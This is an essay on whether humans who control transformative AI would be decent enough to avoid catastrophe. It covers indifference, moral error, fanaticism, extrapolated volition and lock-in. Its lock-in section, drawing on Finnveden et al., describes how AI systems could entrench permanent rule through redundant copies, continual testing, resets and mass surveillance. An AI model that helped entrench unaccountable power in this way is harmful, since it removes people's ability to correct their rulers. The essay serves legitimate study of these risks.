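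A controller might also want things whose production now involves suffering, such as meat, labour or admiration. Habryka argues that a process designed for only one purpose will, with enough optimisation, lose everything that doesn't serve it. He thinks suffering probably exists because it helped animals survive and reproduce, so a process built from scratch for some other purpose wouldn't include it. The ideal cow for producing meat, for instance, is a mass of muscle and fat cells growing on its own, or something like a factory, and neither can feel anything. He says much the same about a ruler who wants admirers or enemies to defeat. And if suffering turned out to be useful for something, a controller who cared about it even a tiny amount would choose another method.

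The argument is convincing about meat, since nobody eats it for the cow's experiences. But it applies to the end of a long process of optimisation, and the intermediate stages can be worse than the beginning. Breeders have spent decades making chickens grow faster. The birds now reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, and many have trouble walking, but they can presumably still suffer. A controller with a very capable AI might skip such stages, or never finish the process because the existing farms worked well enough.

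Some people also want the real thing rather than whatever it produces. The same commenter described a ruler who loves authentic natural environments and doesn't care about animals. If that ruler covered other planets with forests and grassland, the animals there would starve, catch parasites and eat one another, possibly for billions of years. The ruler wouldn't accept an optimised substitute without the suffering, because a wilderness without hungry animals wouldn't be authentic.

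Digital minds are harder to judge. Habryka imagines a system built from scratch for its task, but today's developers train AI models on large amounts of human writing and don't choose most of what the models learn. Nobody knows whether the most efficient way to produce intelligence involves anything like suffering, and a controller who gave digital minds no moral weight would have no reason to find out.

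Another commenter pointed out that Habryka applies his argument only to bad outcomes. If a dictator's ideal servants would be too simple to suffer, his ideal friends might likewise be too simple to enjoy anything. Habryka expects most people to want real, flourishing companions, and he may be right. But if the controller values others only for what they provide, the argument implies a future with hardly anyone in it. That would be better than a future full of torment, but it would lack nearly everything that makes a future worth having.

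### How much a tiny amount of concern can achieve

Habryka falls back on the claim that minuscule concern would be enough to avoid any suffering that remained. The commenter who worried about indifference objected that this works only if avoiding the suffering means sacrificing a minuscule amount and the controller has no other motive for allowing it. Suppose a controller would give up at most one part in a million of some output to spare the beings who produce it. If the painless method reduces output by 1%, the loss is 10,000 times what the controller would accept.

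Abundance makes this less of a problem, just as it makes ordinary generosity easier, because a very rich controller might barely notice the lost 1%. But abundance doesn't help if the controller wants the natural version for its own sake, doesn't believe that the beings can suffer, or has no concern for them at all.

Habryka doubts that anyone has zero concern for all other people. Whenever he has looked into the evidence for such people, he has found it disappointing, and he thinks psychopathy researchers are too eager to find categorically evil people. He also argues that psychopathy, like most things in biology, comes in degrees. One reply was that feelings towards another person range from compassion through indifference to pleasure in their pain, so the existence of a spectrum doesn't imply that everyone is compassionate.

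In the same exchange, Habryka accepted that some people quite likely have no concern for *some* others. I think this concession matters most, because a controller who is indifferent to only some people can still do great harm.

### Decent people who were badly wrong

Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish priest, gave up his own Indigenous forced labourers and campaigned for about fifty years against Spain's treatment of the peoples of the Americas. In 1516 he proposed bringing in African slaves to do the work instead. His goodwill towards strangers was exceptional, but for years it did not extend to Africans. He bitterly regretted the proposal after learning how the Portuguese captured them.

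Other people have been wrong about what would help. From the 1880s to the 1990s, the Canadian government and churches put about 150,000 Indigenous children in residential schools. Some staff believed they were giving the children a better life. The schools punished children for speaking their own languages, and thousands of children died, many of them from tuberculosis.

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably doing something comparably wrong without knowing it. His first argument is inductive, that most societies have been guilty of serious wrongs they didn't recognise, so ours probably is too. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, though they still owned slaves and crucified people.

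Williams also argues that our practices could turn out to be horribly wrong in many different ways. Even if each possible mistake is unlikely, the chance that we are making at least one may be high. For example, if there are 20 possible mistakes, each with an independent 5% chance of being a serious wrong, the chance of at least one serious wrong is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

That figure depends heavily on the candidates being independent. Many of them may raise the same underlying question, such as whether a being must be able to reason for its suffering to matter much. If either all 20 were wrongs or none were, the chance would still be only 5%. The inductive argument has a weakness too, since people today know about past mistakes and have looked for similar ones. But slave-owners could also point to barbarities their ancestors had given up, and factory farming could plausibly be a wrong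 that most people now support with their money.

Some people reject the idea of an undiscovered moral mistake. Linch (2019), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, notes that Williams assumes moral objectivism (the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks) or something close to it. A reader of *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post that borrows Williams's title, objected that people in a hundred years might condemn the society of 2025, but that no single point of view is the true one. If so, a controller can't be mistaken in Williams's sense. The practical problem remains, because they could still do things that their victims, and perhaps their own later selves, would find appalling.

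By Williams's definition, a moral catastrophe must be serious and large, and a broad part of society must share the responsibility. Linch explains that a dictator's unilateral act doesn't qualify. The argument is still relevant to a single controller, because controllers usually share the blind spots of the societies they grow up in. A Roman emperor with a transformative AI might have ended hunger throughout the empire and also supplied it with an unlimited number of slaves.

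### How narrow the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) make the related argument that a future that achieves most of the possible value is a narrow target. A society could be rich, free and peaceful and still miss it by mistreating digital minds, misunderstanding what makes a life go well, or leaving nearly all the resources of space unused or badly used.

They suggest that the value of the future may behave like several factors multiplied together. If there are ten factors and a society gets each 80% right, it achieves only about 11% of the possible value (0.8 to the tenth power). If it gets nine completely right and scores zero on the tenth, it achieves nothing. A controller with good intentions and ordinary moral opinions would probably get at least one important thing wrong.

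One objection is that the factors may add up rather than multiply, in which case 80% on each gives 80% overall. Another is that value may level off, so that a world with ten billion happy people is already nearly as good as a world can be. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that such views can still set a high bar if harms keep adding up after the benefits have levelled off. A small proportion of a very large civilisation could then contain enough suffering to outweigh the good in the rest.

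Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, missing the best future is different from causing a catastrophe. A world with 11% of the possible value might be far better than any that has existed, and Herd hoped only that most people would make the world vastly better. Their argument is therefore a strong reason to care who the controller is, but a weaker reason to doubt that minimal decency is enough to avoid disaster. Las Casas's proposal and the residential schools are better evidence that it is not enough, because the people in charge meant well and others suffered terribly.

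Williams recommends treating moral inquiry as urgent, and keeping enough resources and flexibility in reserve to change course quickly when we discover a mistake. A controller could do both only if they suspected they might be wrong.

### The three marks of a fanatic

Some people never suspect it. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and several co-authors define the ideological fanatic by three characteristics:

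- absolute certainty about both facts and morals, usually resting on a leader, a party or a sacred text
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"
- a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence

All three come in degrees, and the most dangerous people are high on all of them. A Nazi who remained open to evidence might change his mind, and someone who hated a group but ruled out violence would do much less harm. Strong conviction alone doesn't make a fanatic. Martin Luther King held views that were radical for his time, but he listened to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

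Fanaticism differs from the malevolent traits, because many fanatics will sacrifice themselves for their cause, while malevolent people tend to be selfish.

### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

Althaus and his co-authors think fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They found 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%.

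They classed an atrocity as fanatical if it involved totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism, and they judged ideology to be one of its few most important causes. Eight of the ten atrocities on their list qualify, including the killings under Stalin and Mao and the Taiping Rebellion, in which the followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war in China that killed more than 20 million people. The Second World War accounts for three of the ten. The two exceptions are Leopold's Congo, which they attributed mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attributed mainly to rivalry between states.

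They say that they aren't historians and that many of these choices are debatable. Counting the Second World War as one event would free two places on the list. Adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven. But the Second World War, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping Rebellion together killed over 100 million people by almost any count, so the broad finding doesn't depend on these choices.

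The rule about intention matters more. Althaus and his co-authors included only deliberate mass killing, so they left out the roughly 30 million deaths of the Great Leap Forward and the 25 to 30 million deaths in the famines of British India. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. They use this rule because they think deliberate killing reveals what people want, and that what powerful people want will matter more as technology gives them greater control over events.

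This rule is sensible for studying fanatics, but it also excludes most of the deaths caused by indifference, so we can't use the list to judge whether fanaticism is more dangerous than indifference. If the Indian famines were counted as one event, they would easily have made the top ten, whose entries average 18 million deaths.

The list is also limited as evidence about controllers. Althaus and his co-authors say the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had strong malevolent traits, and they name Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Their atrocities therefore can't show what a fanatic without such traits would do with absolute power. The best evidence on that comes from the leaders' followers, many of whom were ordinary people who took part in mass murder because they believed in the cause.

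### Whether liberals and technocrats are so different

Most Western readers already dislike the three ideologies on the list. Critics can reasonably object that people with confident liberal or technocratic views have also done terrible things, which a study built around communism, fascism and religion will tend to miss.

The Indian famines are the strongest example. In 1874 Sir Richard Temple, a British official, imported large amounts of rice to prevent a famine in Bihar, and very few people died. His superiors and the press condemned the expense. When famine struck southern India two years later, the government sent Temple to keep costs down. He knew from Bihar how to prevent mass deaths, but he cut the ration for men doing hard labour to a pound of grain a day and a little money. Officials believed generous relief would make people dependent and interfere with the grain trade. More than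 five million people died in that famine.

Democracies have also used violence in the name of science. During the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people whom officials considered unfit to have children. The Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927 by eight votes to one. Many supporters of sterilisation thought of themselves as progressive.

Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge that colonialism and laissez-faire ideology worsened the Indian famines, but they don't think anyone deliberately caused the starvation. They also regard classical liberalism as close to the opposite of fanaticism, because it asks people to agree on procedures such as elections and fair trials rather than on ultimate truths. That leaves room for the possibility that everybody is wrong. In their data on the largest atrocities, fanatics account for 69% of deaths and democracies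 for less than 3%.

This defends liberal institutions better than it defends liberals. The figure for democracies is low partly because the rule about intention excludes famines. An official so certain of free trade that he lets people starve is no longer acting as liberalism recommends, even if he calls himself a liberal. A controller who held absolute power in the name of liberty would have no elections or courts to make them more modest. It would be safer to judge candidates by how certain they are and how they would treat people who disagree than by their creed.

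### How many fanatics there are, and whether they can rule

Althaus and his co-authors estimate very roughly that 500 million to a billion people, or 6 to 12% of humanity, are ideological fanatics. They relied mostly on surveys and treated support for ideological violence as the best available sign of fanaticism.

Habryka thinks this estimate is absurd. He says the definition describes people who defend their beliefs at all costs, while the count includes hundreds of millions who gave a certain answer to a pollster. He adds that most people caught up in extreme movements become more moderate when those around them do. His critics replied that the definition describes the extreme case and the surveys capture milder ones. One thought that perhaps a quarter of the 200 to 250 million Christians in the estimate might be fanatics in the strict sense. Habryka seems right that the estimate is much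 too high for the definition. But milder fanatics could still be dangerous, because someone who would give up their beliefs under social pressure may never face any once they control a transformative AI.

A separate survey by Althaus and his co-authors, of 1,084 people in six countries, bears more directly on what such people might want. Some respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist we should create it, chose "forever" as how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. The share who gave all three answers was 11 to 14% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

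Someone who gave all three answers could still have more empathy than sadism. The samples were small, about 180 people per country if split equally, and it is easy to condemn imaginary evildoers in a questionnaire. We also don't know whether people would keep these views after reflection. Still, the figures are well above the guessed 1% of people who have more sadism than empathy, which suggests that the balance between the two is the wrong thing to measure.

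Habryka is also optimistic because he thinks that creating vast numbers of people to punish would take fanatical devotion, and that rulers whose minds worked so badly would lose power to competitors. Historical cases count against this. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took office, and Lenin was calling for a "bloody war of extermination" in 1906. Althaus and his co-authors explain that such fanatics succeed by compartmentalising, reasoning practically about whatever brings them power and dogmatically about the rest. The Soviet Union, for example, could build nuclear weapons while its leaders insisted on official doctrine elsewhere. An instruction-following AI would make compartmentalising easier, since it could do the practical reasoning for fanatics.

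### What each threshold would let through

A threshold fails if somebody could meet it and still do enormous harm. The three proposed standards of decency fail in different places:

| Source of harm | No sadism | Some goodwill towards people in general | Some goodwill towards every being affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Fails | Fails if the neglected are a minority, animals or digital minds | Holds |
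| Moral error | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ideological certainty | Fails, unless wanting to punish evil people counts as sadism | Fails if the fanatic hates only a minority | Holds against hatred, but not against violence meant to help its victims |

The last entry covers people such as the inquisitors who tortured heretics partly in the hope of saving their souls. An inquisitor could sincerely wish his victim well and still torture him, believing that a few days of pain could spare him eternal damnation, and more goodwill might even have made the inquisitor more determined.

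Requiring goodwill towards every being would therefore rule out indifferent people and most fanatics, but it would also exclude a large part of humanity. It would do little about moral error, because the people judging the candidates would often make the same mistakes. For example, a panel of decent Romans, most of them slave-owners themselves, would have approved a kind slave-owner.

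## Whether reflection would correct a flawed controller

A Roman slave-owner who controlled a transformative AI could ask it what slavery did to the people he owned, hear every argument against the practice, and spend centuries thinking it over. If he would end up freeing his slaves, it matters much less that he saw nothing wrong with slavery when he took control. The argument for a low threshold depends on a similar assumption, that time and good advice improve what a person wants.

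Defenders of this premise often describe it in terms of extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the person they wished to be.

### What extrapolated volition means

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an imaginary man, Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

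In a harder case, Fred wants to murder a man named Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but he invented this reason and really just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the thought of the murder would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the wish to kill Steve out of Fred's volition.

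A flawed controller would need this kind of correction, but it works on Fred only because he already disapproves of his own hatred. If he were proud of his hatred, the same procedure might not remove it.

Yudkowsky also describes ways the answer could be unclear. A volition has "spread" if it could turn out several ways, depending on chance or on something nobody can compute. It is "muddled" if it contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until they get one. It is "distant" if it would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. He wanted distant volitions to count more as reasons to prevent things than as reasons to do them. For example, if our remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a reason not to destroy the world's cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them.

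### Why Yudkowsky wanted to ask everyone

Yudkowsky proposed this for humankind as a whole. The word "coherent" in his title refers mostly to combining many people's volitions and acting where they strongly agree. (One person's version is therefore better described as just an extrapolated volition, though many writers call it a CEV anyway.)

One of his reasons was fairness. He called the programmers of such an AI "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. He also worried that they would be wrong. People who wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles never seemed to ask what would happen if the principles were mistaken, and he didn't trust even the wisest people to get them right the first time.

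He had another reason that applies more directly to a lone controller. His definition requires that people "had grown up farther together", because people become nicer partly by dealing with one another. He didn't want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. A controller surrounded by obedient machines would be closer to that isolation than most people are, since they could invite others to argue with them but also send them away.

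### Habryka's argument about Putin

In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, applied the idea to a single person whom most of his readers considered a villain.

Habryka argues that people exaggerate how depraved their enemies are. People in almost every country think that hostile foreign leaders are evil and their own are just, and they can't all be right. They also tend to assume that someone who is bad in one way is bad in every way. He thinks true crime podcasts similarly overstate the depravity of the criminals they cover. He accepts that evil and power are correlated, but thinks competence mostly explains who reaches the top. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil.

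Those two claims are at least compatible. Narrowing about 144 million Russians to one leader takes about 27 halvings, and narrowing them to the worst tenth takes only a little over three of those halvings.

Habryka then notes that bad rulers, like other people, have friends, family and a sense of beauty. If a ruler no longer had to be cruel to keep power, and could learn any fact and make himself wiser, these attachments would have much more influence on what he wanted. Habryka expects that the vast majority of people, including those we call bad, would then choose a world full of flourishing beings. These might be the ruler's descendants, copies of him, or strange new minds that still had something human about them.

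Habryka considers revenge the strongest objection. A ruler who hated a man called Bob could torture him forever, and could do the same to thousands of other enemies. Habryka agrees that this would be terrible, but he thinks it could outweigh a flourishing civilisation only if the ruler kept creating new victims. To make trillions of copies of Bob, the ruler would need odd beliefs about why hurting a copy counts as hurting Bob.

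The point about exaggeration is a good reason to distrust lurid stories about foreign leaders. It implies that the usual estimates of their cruelty are too high, but not by how much. One commenter who thought Habryka's critics were being tribal still named Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, as an extreme counterexample.

### What Habryka does not claim

Habryka's conclusion is narrower than his title might suggest. He doesn't think morality is objective or that every intelligent mind would eventually discover it. He expects most animals and AI systems to end up with very different values, and thinks even humans might diverge radically from one another. He would prefer his own extrapolated volition to Putin's.

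He also calls it rare, not impossible, for someone to want others to suffer however much they reflect. He puts the chance that Putin takes that kind of pleasure in suffering at about 3%. He is at least 90% confident that a related problem, Putin wanting people to terrorise, wouldn't ruin the future.

He mainly claims that being a dictator, a ruthless executive or a fraudster doesn't make someone so bad at reflecting that the result would be worse than extrapolating a random non-human mammal or a current AI model, so he prefers Putin's volition to an empty future. He doesn't conclude that the world should go to whoever races hardest for it, and he thinks it might even be right to commit to destroying everything rather than reward such a person.

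The most important limit on Habryka's argument is that it assumes Putin has a powerful AI that really is trying to help him and keeps him from making stupid mistakes. Habryka said in the comments that most worlds in which Putin ended up in power would probably be "much dumber" than that, and that his argument didn't cover them. The premise about time and advice has to cover those worlds too, because it is about what controllers would actually do.

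### Whether people would agree after reflecting

Even if reflection improved everyone, it might not lead them to the same values. In *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned why so many people who worry about AI values worry so little about human ones.

Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by slightly wrong goals could be worth almost nothing. For instance, a powerful being that cared about happiness but not about boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. This is possible because two goals can lead to the same actions in familiar situations but very different ones in extreme situations. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning applies to humans too. Some of his friends hold views that would permit the endless repetition.

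A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian cares mainly about preventing suffering. Both would treat a child's toothache, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then end on opposite sides of the map. Selfishness causes a simpler disagreement. Bob wants good things for Bob, Sally wants them for Sally, and both may still want this after centuries of thought.

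The claim that people would converge if they thought for long enough is, in Carlsmith's words, a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and he seems right that nobody has tested it. But he also thinks that a great many humans would do far better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, so he and Habryka disagree less than it first appears. Habryka's view requires only that most people end up somewhere good after reflection, not that they all end up in the same place. Carlsmith's argument is a stronger objection to the view that an enlightened controller would want the same things as oneself.

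### A procedure that nobody has defined

A commenter on Habryka's post who had worked on proposals for extrapolating volition objected that predicting the result of a process makes no sense unless the process is defined. In practice, the proposals amount to simulating a person for a very long time, and that person might go insane or be replaced by something that no longer resembled them.

Habryka replied that he had linked to the standard definition. LessWrong's reference page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that predicts what an idealised version of us would want, but a programmer couldn't turn that description into a working system. Habryka also said that even if the procedure sometimes drove people mad, that would be no reason to expect a worse result from Putin than from anyone else. This is a fair defence of Putin relative to other people, but it doesn't help us predict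 whether anybody's result would be good.

The details could matter a great deal. Another commenter described someone who enjoys the feeling of heat in their mouth and doesn't know that chillies and hot soup produce it in different ways. Learning this wouldn't determine whether they value temperature, spiciness, both or neither. The commenter thought the person's own wishes about how to resolve such questions would settle it, but people may not have clear wishes about that either. Yudkowsky left open whether different reasonable definitions of volition would lead to much the same end point.

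A third critic asked whether Habryka would accept a plan for making AI safe that was as vague as his argument. Habryka answered that he didn't find his argument very reassuring, but that the decision was high-stakes either way.

### Cruelty that outlives its purpose

The objection that rulers come to value ruthlessness for its own sake resembles a point in the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Mill wrote that people first want money, power and fame because these bring other things, and end up wanting them for themselves.

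Habryka hopes that reflection would weaken such habits, partly because he thinks people try not to let their values depend on accidents of their past. They sometimes succeed, but learning where a value came from doesn't always weaken it. Someone who loves the piano because their parents made them practise won't usually stop loving it when they realise this. A ruler could likewise understand exactly how he became ruthless and be glad it happened.

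A wish for punishment might survive in a similar way. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, raised the case of a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. Habryka replied that true beliefs are useful, and that almost nobody with an intact mind would keep such an important false belief once they knew everything. Ruthenis answered that the wish might no longer depend on the belief. The zealot may have come to think that a just world contains a hell, and could go on thinking so after losing their faith. Someone else added that a controller with godlike powers could take over God's role as judge.

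The six-country survey by Althaus and his co-authors asked people whether we should create hell if it didn't exist. Anyone who agrees already wants the punishment whether or not their religion is true, so correcting their factual beliefs might not change their minds. Habryka proposed surveying people about whether they would want to keep false beliefs, and said his case would be harder to make if they did.

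Hatred of a particular person may be even harder for reflection to correct. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought Habryka's account of hating Bob was far too intellectual. Sotala argued that someone obsessed with Bob wouldn't consider whether copies of him counted. They would be furious that Bob wasn't suffering even more, and once his pain reached its limit, making more Bobs would be the only way left to hurt him.

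Habryka thought this looked like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse. Sotala agreed that some would be glad to lose it, but thought others would realise that Bob would suffer less if they stopped hating him, and so would reflect only in ways that protected the hatred. They would be like a version of Fred who was proud of wanting to kill Steve.

### Learning first or fixing loyalties first

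According to the pessimistic reply to Habryka with the estimate that 5 to 50% of people value others' suffering, whether reflection corrects a controller may also depend on whether they first gain knowledge or the power to alter their own mind. If Hitler had gained perfect knowledge first, he might have discovered that Jews hadn't caused the things he blamed on them and given up his antisemitism. But if he had first gained the power to alter his own mind, he might have made his hatred permanent, whatever he learned later.

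A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a ruler is 90% sure that a minority poisoned the harvest and caused the famine that killed his parents. A plant disease was really responsible. He gives his own satisfaction a weight of 1. Without the suspicion, he would give the minority's satisfaction a weight of 0.01, and complete certainty of its guilt would lower that by 0.05. His current weight is therefore:

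0.01 − (0.9 × 0.05) = −0.035

A negative weight means the controller wants the minority to be worse off. His AI offers to teach him the truth about anything and to make his loyalties permanent.

| Stage | Learns first | Fixes his loyalties first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −0.035 | −0.035 |
| After the first step | Learns about the plant disease: 0.01 | Makes his attitude permanent: −0.035 |
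| After the second step | Makes his attitude permanent: 0.01 | Learns about the plant disease: −0.035 |

The ruler who learns first ends up with slight goodwill toward the minority. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources, as in the earlier calculation, he would give them about 1% of what he kept for himself. The ruler who fixes his loyalties first would give something up to hurt them. Both started with the same character, had the help of an equally obedient and truthful AI, and finish with the same knowledge. Neither will regret his choice, because each judges it by the values he now has.

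Several people who discussed the reply thought that hardly anyone would lock in their values so early. One argued that it would be irrational, since the ruler's hatred rests on a belief and he should want the hatred to change if the belief is false. Another called it a dumb move that a superintelligent adviser would warn against. They may be right about most people, but this ruler doesn't think his hatred might be mistaken. He may see it as loyalty to his parents and fear that a very clever AI could talk him out of it. Another participant could imagine religious people locking in their values to make sure they never lost their faith.

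Leaving everything open to change is risky too. In a story by Scott Alexander, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder, but accepts a million dollars to become 1% less reluctant. That change makes it easier for him to accept the next pill. If each change to a controller's mind left 99.9% of their concern for others, about 37% would remain after 1,000 changes and less than 1% after 5,000. It might be sensible for controllers to let an earlier version of themselves veto large changes, but that version could also block moral improvements, as a Roman slave-owner might veto a change that would turn him against slavery.

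Learning the facts first isn't a complete solution either, because a biased person can know them all and still draw the conclusions they prefer. They may need to reason better before the facts can help, but that already means changing how their mind works.

One participant replied that the order shouldn't matter, since Yudkowsky meant the procedure to consider every possible path. If some paths led the ruler to goodwill and others to hatred, his volition would have a large spread. In such cases, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. This is a good answer for a calculation of what somebody would want, but a controller who actually changes their own mind follows only one path, and may choose it while they still hate the people it will affect.

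### A controller who never reflects

Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Habryka's post, worried more about whether Putin would reflect at all than about where his reflection would lead. People dislike changing their minds, and they may not listen when an AI tells them something strange or implies that they are bad.

Habryka had trouble imagining that Putin would stay the same if he controlled a transformative AI. He reasoned that Putin understands the value of intelligence and information and probably doesn't want to die, so Putin could improve himself slowly over centuries. Habryka thought Putin would have to make an effort to stay the same for that long. But others pointed out that a ruler can become much better informed without questioning what he wants. He might use the AI to keep his brain healthy and sharpen his memory without ever feeling a sudden rush of compassion. One commenter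 thought that narcissists would find reflection painful and avoid it by seeking ever more praise.

Even people who think about morality for a living don't always act on their conclusions. In a 2014 study, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors about their views and behaviour. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, and the groups didn't differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in how many had done so.

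Abundance might narrow that gap, because a controller whose AI could make perfect meat without animals would give up nothing by acting on the ethicists' view. The study is more troubling for changes a controller would find unpleasant, such as admitting a terrible wrong or letting a hated rival go free.

An AI could urge its controller to reconsider, but an instruction-following AI would stop when told to. Yudkowsky imagined giving Fred a genie that would explain why his wish was dangerous, but would grant it anyway once Fred ordered it to stop talking back. He saw little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. With an obedient AI, such a wish would also endanger many people besides the controller, who could order the AI never to mention them.

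## Entrenchment and the loss of correction

A ruler who refuses to reflect has usually been a temporary problem, because rulers die, lose wars or fall to their rivals. Entrenchment is a state in which nobody can any longer remove or correct a ruler or a set of values, so those limits would no longer apply. It would make a bad controller worse, but it is also a risk under a good one, who may change, make a terrible mistake or hand power to somebody else, and by then it may be too late to object.

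### How AI could make rule permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, examine why past regimes ended and whether AI could remove each cause. They list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion at home. Hitler's regime was meant to last a thousand years but ended after 12 because Germany lost a war, whereas a government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemy to defeat it.

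Medicine that kept a ruler from ageing might matter less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years without ageing, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. A longer life would therefore help a ruler a lot only if they no longer depended on human soldiers and officials.

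The ruler's goals could also outlive the ruler. Writing preserves only a little of what a person thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. An AI could learn a ruler's wishes in great detail, and later officials could consult a fresh copy of it whenever a new question arose.

Computers can keep such records almost perfectly by storing several copies and going with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, independently of the others, and the system repairs any bad copy at the end of the year. With three copies, the chance that at least two go wrong in the same year is about 0.03%. With five, the chance that at least three do is about 0.001%. Every extra pair of copies makes an error much rarer, and keeping them on different continents prevents a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

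It would be harder to keep the AI systems loyal while they learned about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing each system in many simulated situations, resetting it often to an earlier state, and having other copies supervise it. The regime could also keep the systems away from any argument that seemed to change their values. It could even stop all philosophical inquiry, so values that made no sense on reflection might last because nobody was allowed to examine them.

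Loyal AI systems could also watch everyone else. At 2022 prices, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. There were far too few chips to assign an AI system of that size to every person, but Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer. They also think a dominant regime could maintain control with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building extremely destructive weapons or escaping into space to found a rival civilisation.

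A government could end up ruling forever without anyone having planned it. It could make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to become secure for a few centuries. Even a well-meaning controller would have reasons to start, such as surviving a period of very rapid change or preventing a tyrant from taking over, and each later step could also look like a sensible precaution.

### Whether any regime could last so long

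Finnveden and colleagues claim that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, which might never happen. They are fairly confident that AI could preserve goals and hold off opponents, but less sure that the systems' values would never drift. Even so, they think a regime willing to stagnate could last for millions of years on Earth. They put the probability that a society could stay stable for trillions of years at 20% or more, and think aliens are most likely to disrupt it.

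Numbers like these deserve some suspicion, because no government has lasted even a few thousand years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a highly centralised world might be unusually vulnerable to hacking. Majority voting among the loyal systems protects only against independent errors, so it would fail if they all shared a single flaw.

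Bad values might also fade if careful thought led everyone to similar moral views, unless the regime refused to engage in it. Finnveden and colleagues hope few would refuse, though a controller afraid of losing their faith might.

These doubts weaken the claim that a regime could last trillions of years more than the claim that it could last a few centuries. Even a regime that lasted three hundred years would outlive everyone who remembered another kind of government, unless medicine had extended their lives.

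### The good emperors and Commodus

Rome had an unusually good series of absolute rulers from 96 to 180. Nerva passed over his relatives and adopted Trajan, a capable general. Hadrian succeeded Trajan, possibly because the empress Plotina falsely claimed that the dying Trajan had adopted him. Hadrian's first choice of heir died, so he adopted Antoninus Pius on condition that Antoninus adopt the young Marcus Aurelius.

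Edward Gibbon, in *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines*, thought the human race had been happiest and most prosperous under the Antonine emperors, though he gave little weight to the empire's slaves. But he saw that this happiness and prosperity depended on "the character of a single man". The senate and the laws could not correct a bad emperor, although they could make a good one look better.

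Then Marcus left the empire to his son Commodus, who was 18. The emperors before Marcus had adopted their heirs when they had no surviving sons to choose, although people sometimes present the adoptions as a wise system that he abandoned. (Antoninus's two sons both seem to have died before he became emperor, although Gibbon believed he had passed over them for the good of Rome.) Adoption worked for four successions, partly by luck.

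Ancient writers disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen Commodus's cruelty. Cassius Dio, who was a senator under Commodus and had seen him at close quarters, describes him in *Roman History* as "not naturally wicked" but simple and cowardly, so that his companions led him into cruelty. A much later and less reliable biography, which appears in Sententiae Antiquae's *Marcus Aurelius Would Have Done Better to Have Had No Sons*, describes him as vicious from early childhood. At twelve, he supposedly found his bath too cool and ordered the attendant thrown into the furnace. The slave who received the order burned a sheepskin instead, so that the smell would convince Commodus it had been carried out.

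If Dio was right, a test of character might have passed Commodus at 18, but if the biographer was right, his father had years of warning and chose him anyway. The sheepskin story may be invented, but it shows a kind of protection that people under an entrenched controller would lose. A human servant could pretend to obey Commodus, while an instruction-following AI would have carried out his order.

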